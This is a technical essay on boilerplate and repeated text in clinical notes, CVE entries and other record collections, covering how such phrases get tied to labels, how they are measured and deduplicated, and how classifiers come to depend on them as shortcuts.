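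The next stage is AI reading records that AI wrote. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, simulated this with records of 300 hospital admissions that predated language models. They padded each record with an equal length of AI summaries of the earlier notes, copied text or template filler, and had another model summarise the hospital stay. Copied text and filler made little difference. The AI summaries made the result slightly worse, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale when they made up half the record. Copied notes that a model had reworded had no such effect, so the content of the AI summaries caused the drop, not their style. This finding applies to summarisation, though, and a classifier could still use the style as a clue to where a record came from.

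Liu and colleagues also planted a possible diagnosis that nothing else in the record supported. The main model they tested repeated it in 16% to 25% of its summaries, depending on how often the diagnosis accompanies the patient's main illness. In their example of how such a phrase might arise, a doctor writes that a cancer is unlikely to have come back, only because the patient keeps asking, and an AI scribe interprets this to mean that the doctor is considering a recurrence. If later models repeat the phrase, it spreads through the record much as a copied paragraph does.

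### Billing, law and liability

Some wording is compulsory, such as the regulator's address in American recall letters, while other wording is there to help with payment or protect the author. Many commentators blame the length of American clinical notes on the billing codes of Medicare, the public insurance programme, which set out what a doctor has to document. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool called TRACE for removing such text, also cites fear of lawsuits.

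The evidence for these causes is weaker than the evidence for the repetition. Rule and colleagues found that notes for visits billed at level 4 were 28% longer than notes for level 3, but more complicated visits are billed at higher levels and take more words to describe, so an observational study can't show whether billing made the notes longer. Medicare reduced its documentation requirements for outpatient visits in 2019 and changed them again in 2021. If billing codes encourage stock wording, boilerplate should differ between notes written before and after those changes, and a classifier could use the difference to tell roughly when a note was written.

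### The Linux kernel's opening sentence

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of security flaws in software. Each entry has a number and a short description, and many software makers issue entries for their own products. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, gained the right to do so on 13 February 2024, according to *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026).

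A week later the US National Vulnerability Database published an entry, *CVE-2024-26581 Detail*, that begins "In the Linux kernel, the following vulnerability has been resolved:". The entry lists kernel.org as the source. The sentence comes from *bippy*, a script by the senior kernel developer Kroah-Hartman (2024). The script takes a programmer's message describing the fix, deletes the sign-offs, and puts the same opening sentence in front of what remains. A comment in the code cites the CVE programme's rules for descriptions as the reason.

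People still decide which fixes receive a number. For the first full kernel release under the new system, three team members read every patch and voted on it, one of them said in a statement on LWN, a Linux news site. The team gives numbers to many fixes because almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, as the Linux kernel's *CVEs* page explains. Melotti (2025), in *Linux CVE workgroup*, estimates that kernel entries rose from about 20 a month to about 60 a week, with over 1,300 more for old fixes. By 2025 the kernel team issued more entries than anyone else, according to LWN's *Kroah-Hartman: Linux CVEs, more than you ever wanted to know*.

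The sentence therefore became common in the CVE list within a couple of years. It identifies the issuer almost perfectly, and the issuer indicates the kind of software. Kernels are prone to memory errors, such as using a piece of memory after freeing it, and have practically no cross-site scripting, which is a flaw in web pages. A classifier that has to predict the type of weakness can therefore rule out cross-site scripting after reading ten words, before it reaches any description of the flaw. The sentence is a provenance mark, but not purely one, because it also correctly names the affected product, which an analyst would want to know.

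Other issuers have a recognisable style but no fixed sentence. Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, note that many of the shortest descriptions contain only a product name and a type of weakness, such as a Microsoft entry that names .NET and Visual Studio, followed by "Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability". To rate the severity of such a flaw, a model can rely only on how serious similar Microsoft entries have been. Their best model chose the right severity level for 62% of the shortest quarter of descriptions and 74% of the longest quarter.

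### Marks from publishing, archiving and de-identification

People also add text to a record after its author finishes it. Kroah-Hartman's script cuts long descriptions at 3,982 characters, because the CVE system limits their length, and adds the mark "---truncated---". Kernel programmers often paste crash logs, which are long, into their messages, so the mark may well be more common for flaws that crash the kernel, even though it looks like independent filler.

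Republishers can add boilerplate of their own. In June 2026, the Linux distribution openEuler issued a security bulletin, *OESA-2026-2582* (2026), that reproduces the kernel's opening sentence after a stock line of its own, "The Linux Kernel, the operating system core itself." A collection that draws on both sources would contain the same flaw twice, with different boilerplate. Archives can also add wording where the original text is missing, such as the error messages among the State Department cables.

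Hospitals have to remove names and other identifying details before they share notes with outsiders, and they usually leave placeholders instead. The style of placeholder depends on the software. MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, has bracketed tags, while its successor, MIMIC-IV, has three underscores. If the two were pooled, a classifier could easily use the placeholders to tell them apart and, since they cover different periods, to guess a note's period. The number of placeholders could also be a clue, because notes on a patient treated at several hospitals will probably name more hospitals, and so contain more placeholders.

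### How a phrase becomes tied to a label

The simplest path is a common cause, such as the workshop, which influences both the closing sentence and the mix of faults. With arrows from cause to effect, this is

closing sentence ← workshop → fault.

For two sites, a short formula gives the strength of the link. Let π be site A's share of the records, b the share of a site's records that contain the phrase, and y the share that belong to the class in question. If the phrase tells a reader nothing within either site, the covariance between phrase and class (how much more often they occur together than they would by chance) is

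π(1 − π)(b_A − b_B)(y_A − y_B).

For the workshops, the covariance is 0.6 × 0.4 × (1 − 0) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.144. The sentence and a power-supply fault occur together in 48% of reports, compared with the 33.6% expected if they were independent. Because the formula multiplies the two differences, the covariance would be zero if both workshops printed the sentence equally often or received the same mix of faults.

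An author or a period can play the same role as the workshop. Periods can be hard to identify because the date on a record isn't always the date its wording was written. Kernel entries for old fixes can have old numbers. For example, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security centre, lists one with a 2022 number that opens with the sentence from 2024. Dixit and colleagues sorted entries by the year in the number, so their training data from 2022 and 2023 may include kernel descriptions written in 2024 or later.

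A patient's condition can also affect both the boilerplate and the label. In the emergency departments that Kashiouris and colleagues studied, clinicians used the AI scribe for 16% of visits overall but only 9% of those in the most urgent category. Urgent patients are also more likely to need a hospital bed. A classifier trained on these notes to predict admission would therefore count phrases typical of the scribe slightly against admission, although the scribe has no influence on who gets a bed. This link would probably weaken if clinicians began to use the scribe for everyone.

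A second path starts with the person who builds the dataset. Suppose a researcher wants to detect sepsis and takes the positive examples from a public database, with placeholders in place of names, and the negative ones from a local hospital that hasn't removed the names. The class determines the source, and the source determines the phrase:

sepsis or not → source → placeholders.

News collections have the same defect when all their true stories come from one agency and begin with its dateline. Each source supplies only one class, so a developer can't compare classes within a source, as they could with workshop A's reports. Every difference in wording between the two hospitals therefore looks like evidence of sepsis.

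On a third path, the author writes the phrase because the outcome is already known, like the GE repair notes that name the replaced part. The kernel's sentence can be an example too. The kernel team doesn't normally give a flaw a number until a fix is in a stable release, and the script adds "has been resolved" after that. In a classifier meant to predict which reported flaws will get a fix, the sentence would be label leakage:

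fix → sentence.

Comparing records within one source wouldn't expose this link, because the sentence would still separate the fixed kernel flaws from the others. To find the problem, a developer needs to know when each part of the record was written, which often isn't clear from the text. Copying makes this harder, since a note dated today may contain last week's plan.

The choice of which records to label can also tie boilerplate to labels. Until April 2026, the US standards institute NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, added severity ratings and weakness types to nearly all CVE entries. It now does so only for flaws on a list of known exploited flaws, and for flaws in software that the federal government uses or considers critical. As a result, most entries from a small firm with no government customers will get a label only if somebody has already exploited the flaw.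 If exploited flaws tend to be severe, the firm's stock phrases will predict high severity in the labelled data, even if most of its flaws are minor.

### Common phrases and rare ones

A phrase that appears in every record, like the address in recall letters, is harmless, and in logistic regression it acts much like the constant b. A phrase in 90% of records is also harmless if it appears equally often in each class. Rule's outpatient notes could be more than half template text without harming a classifier, if every clinic used the same template for every kind of patient.

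A rare phrase can mislead a classifier more than we would expect from its frequency. Suppose a small workshop, C, adds 20 reports to the 1,000 from A and B. All 20 are about power supplies and begin with "Depot return". The covariance between this phrase and power-supply faults is under 0.01, because so few reports contain it. But every report that contains it has the same label, so it is a stronger clue than workshop A's sentence wherever it appears. Its TF-IDF factor is also higher, about 4.9 for "depot" compared with 1.5 for "accordance".

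If the classifier learns the phrase, a test set made from a random fifth of the reports will contain about four from workshop C, and the classifier will probably label all four correctly. When workshop C starts to repair displays, its display reports may all go to the power-supply queue. The number of misrouted reports will then depend on how many workshop C sends, which can't be predicted from the 20 in the old collection.

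The absence of a common phrase can also predict a label. If 98% of the reports end with a standard sentence and the other 2% come from a workshop that repairs only displays, a report without that sentence is likely to describe a display fault. A developer who searches the display reports for suspicious phrases won't find this clue.

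## Counting boilerplate in a collection

A claim that half of a collection is boilerplate can mean several things, depending on what someone counted and what they divided it by. Ten invented repair reports are enough to show how far the answers can differ:

| Text of the report | Reports | Characters in each | Boilerplate characters in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text only | 2 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Free text, then workshop A's closing sentence | 5 | 500 | 56 |
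| Only "No fault found. Unit returned to customer." | 3 | 42 | 42 |

Let cᵢ be the number of characters in report i, bᵢ the number of those that are boilerplate, and n the number of reports.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all characters | Σbᵢ / Σcᵢ | 406 / 6,626 = 6% |
| Average share per report | (1/n) Σ(bᵢ/cᵢ) | 3.56 / 10 = 36% |
| Share of reports with any boilerplate | (reports with bᵢ > 0) / n | 8 / 10 = 80% |
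| Share of reports identical to another | (reports with a twin) / n | 3 / 10 = 30% |
| Share of reports that are surplus copies | (n − distinct texts) / n | 2 / 10 = 20% |

All of these figures are correct. The 6% is low because the two long reports contain most of the characters, while the average per report weights every report equally, including the three short ones. The last two measures don't count boilerplate in reports that differ elsewhere, so they leave out the closing sentence. The 39% given earlier for recall filings is the share of texts that are identical to another text.

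The number of boilerplate characters matters most to a hospital that pays for a language model by text length. For training a classifier, the share of records that contain boilerplate is usually more relevant, because the classifier can learn from one short phrase per record.

Measures can also differ widely in real collections. Cahoon and colleagues ran their tool TRACE on all 435,797 notes of 1,000 patients. It found boilerplate or copied text in 61% of the notes and removed 47.3% of all characters. The average cut per patient was lower, at 38.9%, presumably because longer records are more repetitive.

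### Exact matching

The simplest method counts records as duplicates only if their text is identical. To avoid comparing every pair, a program converts each record into a hash, a short code that is practically unique to its text, and looks for repeated codes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using this method to cut 245 billion web pages to 97 billion for a language model.

A stray space can hide a duplicate, so it helps to normalise the text first. *RefinedGAW* (2026) normalises a collection of German academic web pages by converting everything to lower case, standardising numbers and spaces, and deleting punctuation and accents. Some of these steps are risky for records. Doctors write "?sepsis" when they suspect sepsis, and deleting the punctuation leaves "sepsis". Replacing every number with the same placeholder would make repair reports match when they differ only in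 serial number, but also when they differ only in a measured voltage.

Exact matching finds only the three short reports among the ten. Splitting the reports into sentences before matching would also find the closing sentence, but would still miss any copy with one word changed.

### Near-duplicates and MinHash

The usual measure for texts that differ in only a few words is Jaccard similarity. It divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of different words in both together:

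J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose one technician at workshop A changes the last word of the closing sentence:

- "Unit inspected and tested in accordance with the manual"
- "Unit inspected and tested in accordance with the handbook"

The sentences share eight of their ten distinct words, so J = 0.8. Comparing single words ignores their order, so many programs compare overlapping runs of words, known as shingles. Each sentence has seven three-word runs, and the two share six of eight distinct runs, so J = 0.75. Changing the middle word would affect three runs instead of one and lower the similarity to 0.4.

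The measure does not detect paraphrases. "We checked the unit as the manual prescribes" shares no three-word run with the original, so its similarity is zero, although it means much the same. Similarity is also low when long records share only a short phrase. Two 80-word reports that share only the closing sentence score about 0.05.

Comparing every pair soon becomes expensive. The 16,626 recall filings alone make 138 million pairs. MinHash, a method from the 1990s, avoids most of these comparisons:

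1. A hash function gives each run of words an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text.
2. The program repeats this with other hash functions, perhaps a hundred of them. The list of smallest numbers is the text's signature.
3. It cuts each signature into bands of a few numbers and compares two texts only if they agree on at least one whole band.

This works because the chance that two texts have the same smallest number is exactly J. Each run in the two texts combined is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two minimums match only if that run is in both. *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity* (2025) gives the same argument for a version that also counts how often each word occurs. The share of matching numbers in two signatures therefore estimates J. With k hash functions, the standard error of this estimate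 is √(J(1 − J)/k) (*SomaliWeb v1*, 2026), or about 0.06 for J = 0.5 and k = 64.

The bands make detection a matter of chance. *RefinedGAW* uses 14 bands of eight numbers, so a pair with similarity s becomes a candidate with probability

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

That is 5% for s = 0.5, 56% for 0.7 and 92% for 0.8. The program therefore misses 8% of pairs at 0.8 and picks up many that are less similar. Only 19% to 67% of the candidates reached 0.8, depending on which collections were compared. *SomaliWeb v1*, which covers about a million Somali web pages, also calculates J exactly for every candidate and accepts only pairs of at least 0.8. By this test, 10.6% of the pages were redundant.

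*From Zero to Hero* (2026) shows how much the choice of program matters, using a collection of Armenian texts. Two programs with similar settings gave the same result for 99.2% of 100,000 documents, but the second exactly reproduced only 71.9% of the first one's groups of duplicates. The groups that only one program found had a median similarity of 0.62, below the threshold of 0.72. MinHash is therefore more reliable for counting duplicates than for identifying which records belong together.

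MinHash can also find templates. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) describes using it on Wikipedias in South Slavic languages to remove articles that follow a template and have little content of their own. Reading the largest groups of matches can also reveal boilerplate. *Institutional Books* (2026) reports that, in a collection of scanned books, very large groups of matching paragraphs tended to be either badly scanned tables or boilerplate that earlier cleaning had missed. About 43% of the books had no duplicate paragraphs, so an average over the whole collection would have been a poor guide to where the repetition was.

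### Word sequences that recur in many records

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used a suffix array to find passages repeated in otherwise different texts. They joined all the texts into one long string, took the stretch from every position to the end, and sorted these stretches alphabetically. Stretches that begin with the same passage end up next to each other, so one pass through the list finds every repeat. In C4, a large collection of web pages, they found the same 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times.

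They counted only passages of at least 50 tokens, and this minimum can reverse a comparison. Lee and colleagues also examined LM1B, a collection of single sentences from news sites:

| Collection | Texts with a near-duplicate | Tokens in long repeated passages |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| LM1B (news sentences) | 4.86% | 0.76% |

LM1B looks more repetitive by the first measure and far less so by the second. This is mainly because 90% of its texts are shorter than 50 tokens, so they can't contain a long repeated passage even if they are exact copies. The second measure would not count Workshop A's nine-word sentence for the same reason.

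Accounting researchers use much shorter sequences. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, studied the annual reports of over 15,000 companies outside the United States. They define boilerplate as standard wording so common that it is unlikely to be informative, and measure it as follows:

1. List every run of four words within a sentence, and count how many reports from the same country contain it.
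2. Flag the runs that occur in at least 60% of those reports.
3. Drop the runs that occur in more than 80%. These are mostly harmless phrases such as "as a result of", wording that regulators require, and text from the auditor's letter.
4. Add up the words in all sentences that contain at least one remaining run, and divide by the length of the report.

Boilerplate made up an average of 7.0% of words. Because four words can cause a whole sentence to be counted as boilerplate, a flagged sentence may still contain an important figure. Lang and Stice-Lawrence therefore repeated their analysis without flagging sentences that contained informative numbers, and reached the same conclusions.

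In the workshop reports, the result depends heavily on the two limits. The closing sentence is in 600 of the 1,000 reports, exactly 60%, so the rule flags it. If workshop A had handled ten fewer repairs and workshop B ten more, the sentence would be in 59% and the rule would not flag it. Once both workshops print it, it is in 100% of reports and the rule excludes it as harmless. The opening "Depot return" in workshop C's 20 reports is the strongest clue to the fault, but it is far too rare for the rule to flag.

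*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) applies a similar measure to the annual reports that American companies file with their regulator. It counts a four-word run if at least 75% of companies use it in the same year, and it states no upper limit. In the median report, 29% of the words are in sentences with such a run, a much higher figure than in the international study. Without an upper limit, the measure may include legally required wording that the international study left out, so the difference doesn't prove that American reports contain four times as much boilerplate as others.

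Dyer and colleagues also measured two other kinds of repetition in the same filings. Only 6% of the words in the median report are in sentences that appear word for word elsewhere in that report, but 67% are in sentences that share a run of eight words with the company's report from the year before. This year-to-year repetition resembles copying forward in clinical notes, and a count across companies would miss most of it. The number of boilerplate words tripled between 1996 and 2013, but the median report more than doubled in length, so boilerplate's share of the text grew much less.

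### Predictability in bits

These methods all search for repeated strings. Another approach measures how well a language model predicts the text. In *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text*, Searle, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021) did this with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The model gives each possible next token a probability. If the token that actually follows had probability p, its information content is −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero for a predictable token and large for a surprising one. The average over the text is the cross-entropy, an estimate of how much information each token carries. Researchers often report it as perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy.

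Searle and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on clinical notes from either the American database MIMIC-III or King's College Hospital in London, then tested it on other notes from the same source. For general text, they tested the original GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles.

| Test text | Perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 35.6 | 5.16 |
| King's College Hospital, stroke patients | 9.6 | 3.26 |
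| MIMIC-III, stroke patients | 5.4 | 2.43 |
| MIMIC-III, all patients | 3.2 | 1.66 |

Dividing 5.16 by the highest and lowest clinical figures gives about 1.6 and 3.1. Searle and colleagues conclude that clinical text is roughly 1.5 to 3 times less efficient than general text, meaning that clinicians use that many times as much text to convey the same amount of information.

But the comparison favours this result, because the clinical models were trained on notes from the same source as the test notes, while GPT-2 had no extra training on Wikipedia. When Searle and colleagues tested the London model on MIMIC-III, its cross-entropy rose to about 4.5 bits per token. The MIMIC-III models had a cross-entropy of 6.6 to 6.9 bits per token on the London notes, higher than GPT-2's on Wikipedia. Much of the predictability is therefore specific to one source. Local templates could explain this, but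 so could differences in the kinds of document, since the London notes include outpatient letters and MIMIC-III covers only intensive care.

Text can have low cross-entropy for reasons other than boilerplate. Notes about stroke patients, for example, are predictable partly because strokes have similar symptoms. The average cross-entropy of a whole collection also doesn't identify any phrase that a developer could inspect or remove.

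Searle and colleagues also compared successive notes of the same type from one hospital stay. By ROUGE, a word-overlap score normally used to evaluate summaries, 43% of the previous note reappeared in the next one in MIMIC-III and 49% in London. BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare meanings, gave 58% and 65%. It can recognise paraphrases, but it also scored notes as nearly identical when they differed in small details. ROUGE scores were closer to the researchers' own ratings of 70 pairs. They add that repetition may be informative, since a symptom that recurs in every note may still be present.

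### TRACE: templates, copies and a frequency rule

Most methods must infer from the text alone which parts came from a template. TRACE (Template Reuse And Copied Elements) uses the hospital's logs where they exist. Epic's database lists the templates and earlier notes used in each note, but not which characters came from each source. TRACE identifies these by aligning each source with the finished note. It finds the longest string of characters they share, then recursively searches the remaining text on either side.

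Suppose a template and a note read:

- "Lungs clear. Risks and benefits discussed with the patient, who agrees."
- "Lungs with crackles. Risks and benefits discussed with the patient, who agrees."

The longest common string runs from the first full stop to the end and has 60 characters. The longest match to its left is "Lungs" and the space after it, followed by fragments of one or two letters. TRACE joins matches separated only by white space, then ignores any shorter than 50 characters. It therefore deletes the sentence about risks and benefits but keeps the finding about the lungs. When text is repeated from earlier notes, TRACE keeps the first copy.

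TRACE then uses a frequency rule to look for boilerplate that the logs don't cover, such as text from another hospital. It splits notes into sentences and paragraphs, converts them to lower case, removes extra spaces, and keeps pieces with at least 50 characters, not counting spaces. If a piece occurs in the notes of more than five patients, TRACE treats it as a template and deletes every instance. If a piece occurs more than once in one patient's notes, TRACE treats it as copied and keeps only the first instance.

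Such details determine which phrases the tool finds. Workshop A's closing sentence has 55 characters with spaces and 47 without, not counting the full stop. If the workshop had logs like Epic's, TRACE would identify the sentence from the template. Without such logs, the frequency rule would miss it, even if it appeared in all 1,000 reports.

To check the results, Cahoon and colleagues had two physicians classify the characters in 150 passages selected by each part of TRACE and in 150 random passages, without knowing which were which. The physicians classified 77% to 91% of the text from TRACE as template text and only 0.3% to 6.6% as the author's own writing. In the random passages, they classified 19% to 31% as template text. They agreed with each other on 79% of characters, so even experts often can't tell who or what wrote a passage.

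The second check measured how much template text TRACE misses. Annotators marked the template text in 100 notes, and TRACE caught 86% of it. This counts only passages of at least 50 characters, so missing a shorter phrase doesn't lower the score. The annotators worked from the same list of templates that TRACE uses, so both could have missed a template that wasn't in the logs. Cahoon and colleagues acknowledge that the 86% may be too high.

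Neither check covered copied text, for which there was no reliable standard. This is a bigger gap, because 77% of the characters that TRACE flagged in the 1,000 patients' notes were copied, and another 3% were both copied and templated. The validation therefore applies to the smaller part of what the tool finds. Mistakes with copied text do less damage, though, because one copy always remains.

Changing the 50-character limit makes little difference to the total. TRACE removed 49.0% of the text with a limit of 25, 47.3% with 50 and 45.1% with 75. The choice of collection matters much more. The cut was 24% for a group of liver-transplant patients, 31% for obstetric patients and 30% for general inpatients. It was 12% in MIMIC-III, which has no logs, so only the frequency rule applies. The lower figure may reflect the missing logs, or the smaller number of patients and notes in which a phrase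 could recur. A public dataset can therefore seem cleaner than hospital records only because it offers fewer ways to find boilerplate.

Removing so much text had little effect on later tasks. Cahoon and colleagues compared models that used the original notes with models that used the shortened ones:

| Task | Change in F1 after removal |
|---|---|
| Extracting 13 facts about liver-transplant patients (average) | +0.004 |
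| Extracting 7 facts about deliveries (average) | −0.009 |
| Predicting five-year survival after a transplant | −0.011 |
| Predicting severe bleeding after birth | +0.018 |
| Predicting readmission within 30 days, Stanford | −0.002 |
| Predicting readmission within 30 days, MIMIC-III | +0.007 |

Deleting random passages of the same total length hurt fact extraction more than deleting the passages TRACE picked, so TRACE seems to find text the models can do without. But small changes in F1 can hide larger shifts. With the shortened notes, the readmission models found more of the patients who came back but also raised more false alarms, and the bleeding model did the opposite. These classifiers read only the latest 32,000 tokens of a patient's notes, so removing boilerplate made room for older notes, which could have offset a loss of useful text.

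TRACE still handles checkboxes poorly because it has no special treatment for them. Suppose a physical examination is recorded as a paragraph of boxes, one for each finding. If seven patients have the same boxes ticked, the frequency rule may delete the whole paragraph as a template, including findings that matter. If one box differs, the paragraph no longer matches the others, and all its standard wording may stay. A lightly paraphrased template can also go undetected if it has no matching string of 50 characters.

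### Same prevalence, different link to the label

None of these methods uses the labels, so they can't show whether a phrase is associated with the label. If the 600 closing sentences in the original workshop reports were moved to 600 other reports with the same mix of faults as the whole collection, and nothing else changed, the counts would stay the same even though the sentences would no longer be associated with the label.

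| | Original reports | Rearranged reports |
|---|---|---|
| Power-supply faults with the sentence | 480 of 560 | 336 of 560 |
| Display faults with the sentence | 120 of 440 | 264 of 440 |
| Share of reports with the sentence | 60% | 60% |
| Information about the fault | 0.27 bits | 0 bits |

The sentence makes up the same share of the characters in both collections, and the four-word rule flags the same number of reports. Cross-entropy might change slightly, because a language model could use the description of the fault to predict whether the sentence follows. But an average over all the text wouldn't show where the change came from.

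The downstream results for TRACE also don't show whether the classifiers relied on templates, although those tests used labels. A classifier may rely on a template when it is present and on other features after retraining without it, with the same F1 both times. Cahoon and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on notes from the same health system, so a link between template and outcome would also hold in the test notes. They leave performance at other hospitals to future work.

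Counting is still an easy way to list phrases to compare with the labels. For that purpose, the limits should be much lower than in accounting research or TRACE, because "Depot return" has only 12 characters and appears in 2% of the reports.

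## How a classifier comes to depend on a phrase, and how to prove it

When a boilerplate phrase predicts the label in the training records, a classifier will normally learn to use it. In logistic regression, we can calculate how much weight the classifier gives the phrase. For example, we can fit a classifier to the original 1,000 workshop reports with a single feature x, which is 1 if a report contains workshop A's closing sentence and 0 if it doesn't.

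| | Power-supply faults | Display faults | Odds of a power-supply fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the sentence | 480 | 120 | 4 to 1 |
| Without the sentence | 80 | 320 | 1 to 4 |

Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 4/0.25 = 16. The classifier computes z = b + wx, the natural logarithm of the odds. Without the sentence, z is b, so b has to be ln 0.25, or −1.39. With the sentence, z is b + w, which has to be ln 4, or 1.39. The weight w is therefore the difference, 2.77, which is ln 16. For a single yes-or-no feature, the fitted weight is always the logarithm of the odds ratio.

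Training raises the sentence's weight to 2.77 in small steps. At first the weights are zero and every report has a probability of 0.5, so the error y − ŷ is 0.5 for each power-supply report and −0.5 for each display report. The errors on the reports that contain the sentence add up to 480 × 0.5 − 120 × 0.5 = 180, which pushes the weight up. As the weight increases, the errors on the 480 power-supply reports shrink and those on the 120 display reports grow in size. They cancel when the weight reaches 2.77, because 480 × 0.2 = 120 × 0.8.

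### When words about the fault compete with the phrase

If we now add the word "fuse", the sentence keeps its weight of 2.77. "Fuse" again appears in half of the power-supply reports and 5% of the display reports at each workshop. Because it is equally common at both workshops for a given fault, the two clues are separate pieces of evidence. "Fuse" has an odds ratio of 19, which makes it a slightly better clue than the sentence, and it gets a weight of ln 19, or 2.94.

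| The report contains | Probability of a power-supply fault |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| Only "fuse" | 0.71 |
| Only the closing sentence | 0.68 |
| Both | 0.98 |

This classifier is right for 82.4% of the reports, compared with 80% for the sentence alone. But once workshop B prints the sentence too, every report has a probability above 0.5, and accuracy drops to 56%, as it did without "fuse".

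Real reports have more than one informative word, and the more they have, the less the sentence can affect the result. But a frequent phrase that never varies still has two advantages over those words, the first being that the classifier learns it faster. The first push on "fuse" is (280 − 22) × 0.5 = 129, smaller than the sentence's 180 because fewer reports contain the word. By the time the classifier has fitted the sentence, the push on "fuse" has fallen to 72, because most of the errors behind it have shrunk. If training stops early, the sentence will tend to have a disproportionate share of the weight.

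The other advantage comes from regularisation, a penalty that developers add to keep weights small. It is usually proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Suppose ten different fault words each appear in a different tenth of the power-supply reports. To raise z by 2 in all of these reports, each word needs a weight of 2, and the squares add up to 40. One sentence that appears in all of them needs a single weight of 2, whose square is 4. If the features are single words, "inspected", "tested", "accordance" and "manual" can each have a weight of 0.5, and the squares add up to only 1. TF-IDF offsets part of this advantage because it gives common words smaller values, which then need larger weights.

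These advantages can matter even if the content always gives the right answer. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on artificial data with 300 features. One feature always matched the label. Another, the shortcut, matched it in 90% of the training examples but was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise. The classifier labeled all 1,000 training examples correctly, but on test examples in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, it was right less than 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

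The classifier depends on the shortcut because many sets of weights separate the training examples perfectly, and gradient training drifts towards the smallest. A feature ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for one training example in ten, but the classifier can fit those examples by memorising their noise. New examples have different noise, so accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut held and about 30% where it didn't. Puli and colleagues saw the same dependence with regularisation and in neural networks.

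In the repair reports, serial numbers could serve as the noise. A classifier could use the closing sentence for most of workshop A's reports and memorise the serial numbers of the 120 display units for which the sentence predicts the wrong label. Whether it would do so depends on how prominent the sentence is. The factor of ten was chosen to imitate shortcuts that models learn first, and nobody has measured the equivalent for boilerplate.

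### From logistic regression to transformers

The output layer of a fine-tuned transformer learns from the same error, y − ŷ, as logistic regression. The layers below it also change during training, so we can't predict exactly what the model will learn, but recent theory on simpler networks suggests similar behavior.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies linear networks, which lack the non-linear steps that real ones have. In this model, the error that remains on a feature after training time t is proportional to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and λ is larger for features that more of the examples share. If λ is four times as large for the closing sentence as for "fuse", then when the error on the sentence has fallen to 1% of its initial value, 32% of the error on "fuse" remains.

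More training narrows that gap, but it doesn't make the two features equal. In the simplest case, the final weight of a feature shared by a fraction π of the examples is π/(v + π), where v measures how much examples of the same kind vary. With v = 0.5, a feature in 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.47 and one in 5% gets 0.09. With no variation, both would get 1. The more the records vary, the more the classifier relies on features that most of them share. Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on images, including handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner, which is comparable to a stock phrase. They partly disagree with Puli's explanation, because the shortcut stayed dominant in their model even with training methods that stop the classifier from favouring small weights in this way, so that preference can't be the only cause.

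Transformers can combine words, which a word count can't, but they may still learn a simple cue instead. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a small network trained on data where the true label depends on a combination of two inputs, neither of which predicts anything alone. "Not" and "good" work somewhat like this in a review. A third input agrees with the label in most examples. They proved that the network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. It is then confident about most examples, so the errors are small and it hardly learns the combination. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples that follow it and zero on those that don't, even with enough data for the network to have learned the combination if there were no shortcut. Their simulations suggest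 that with a fixed share of exceptions, the network eventually learns the combination but doesn't forget the shortcut.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it. Boilerplate is about as available as text can be, because it repeats the same words in the same order, often in the same place. The paper also reports that non-linear models were more biased towards available features than linear ones, and that depth increased the bias. That work concerns artificial data and images, but it gives no reason to expect a transformer to be safer than logistic regression.

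### Planted phrases

The direct way to test whether a classifier comes to depend on a phrase is to plant a meaningless one in the training texts. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, removed "honestly" from Yelp reviews, then added it to none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. BERT, fine-tuned on these reviews, chose the right rating for 63% of test reviews with the same pattern. When they reversed the pattern in the test reviews, so that all the one-star reviews contained "honestly", it was right for 36%. On a dataset of texts labelled with four emotions, accuracy fell from 91% to 20%.

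Two variations are closer to real boilerplate. In the first, Zhou and colleagues replaced the single word with any of 15 phrases such as "frankly speaking". Reversing the pattern still lowered accuracy on Yelp by 19 points, compared with 27 for the single word, so varied wording weakened the shortcut without removing it. In the second, they used the template "I wrote this review in", followed by a country in some reviews and a city in others. Accuracy still fell by 27 points even though the test reviews named places that weren't in the training set, so BERT had evidently learned the kind of word that fills the blank. A reversed pattern is a harsh test, though, because it makes the cue point to the wrong answer, while a new template in real life might only make the cue useless.

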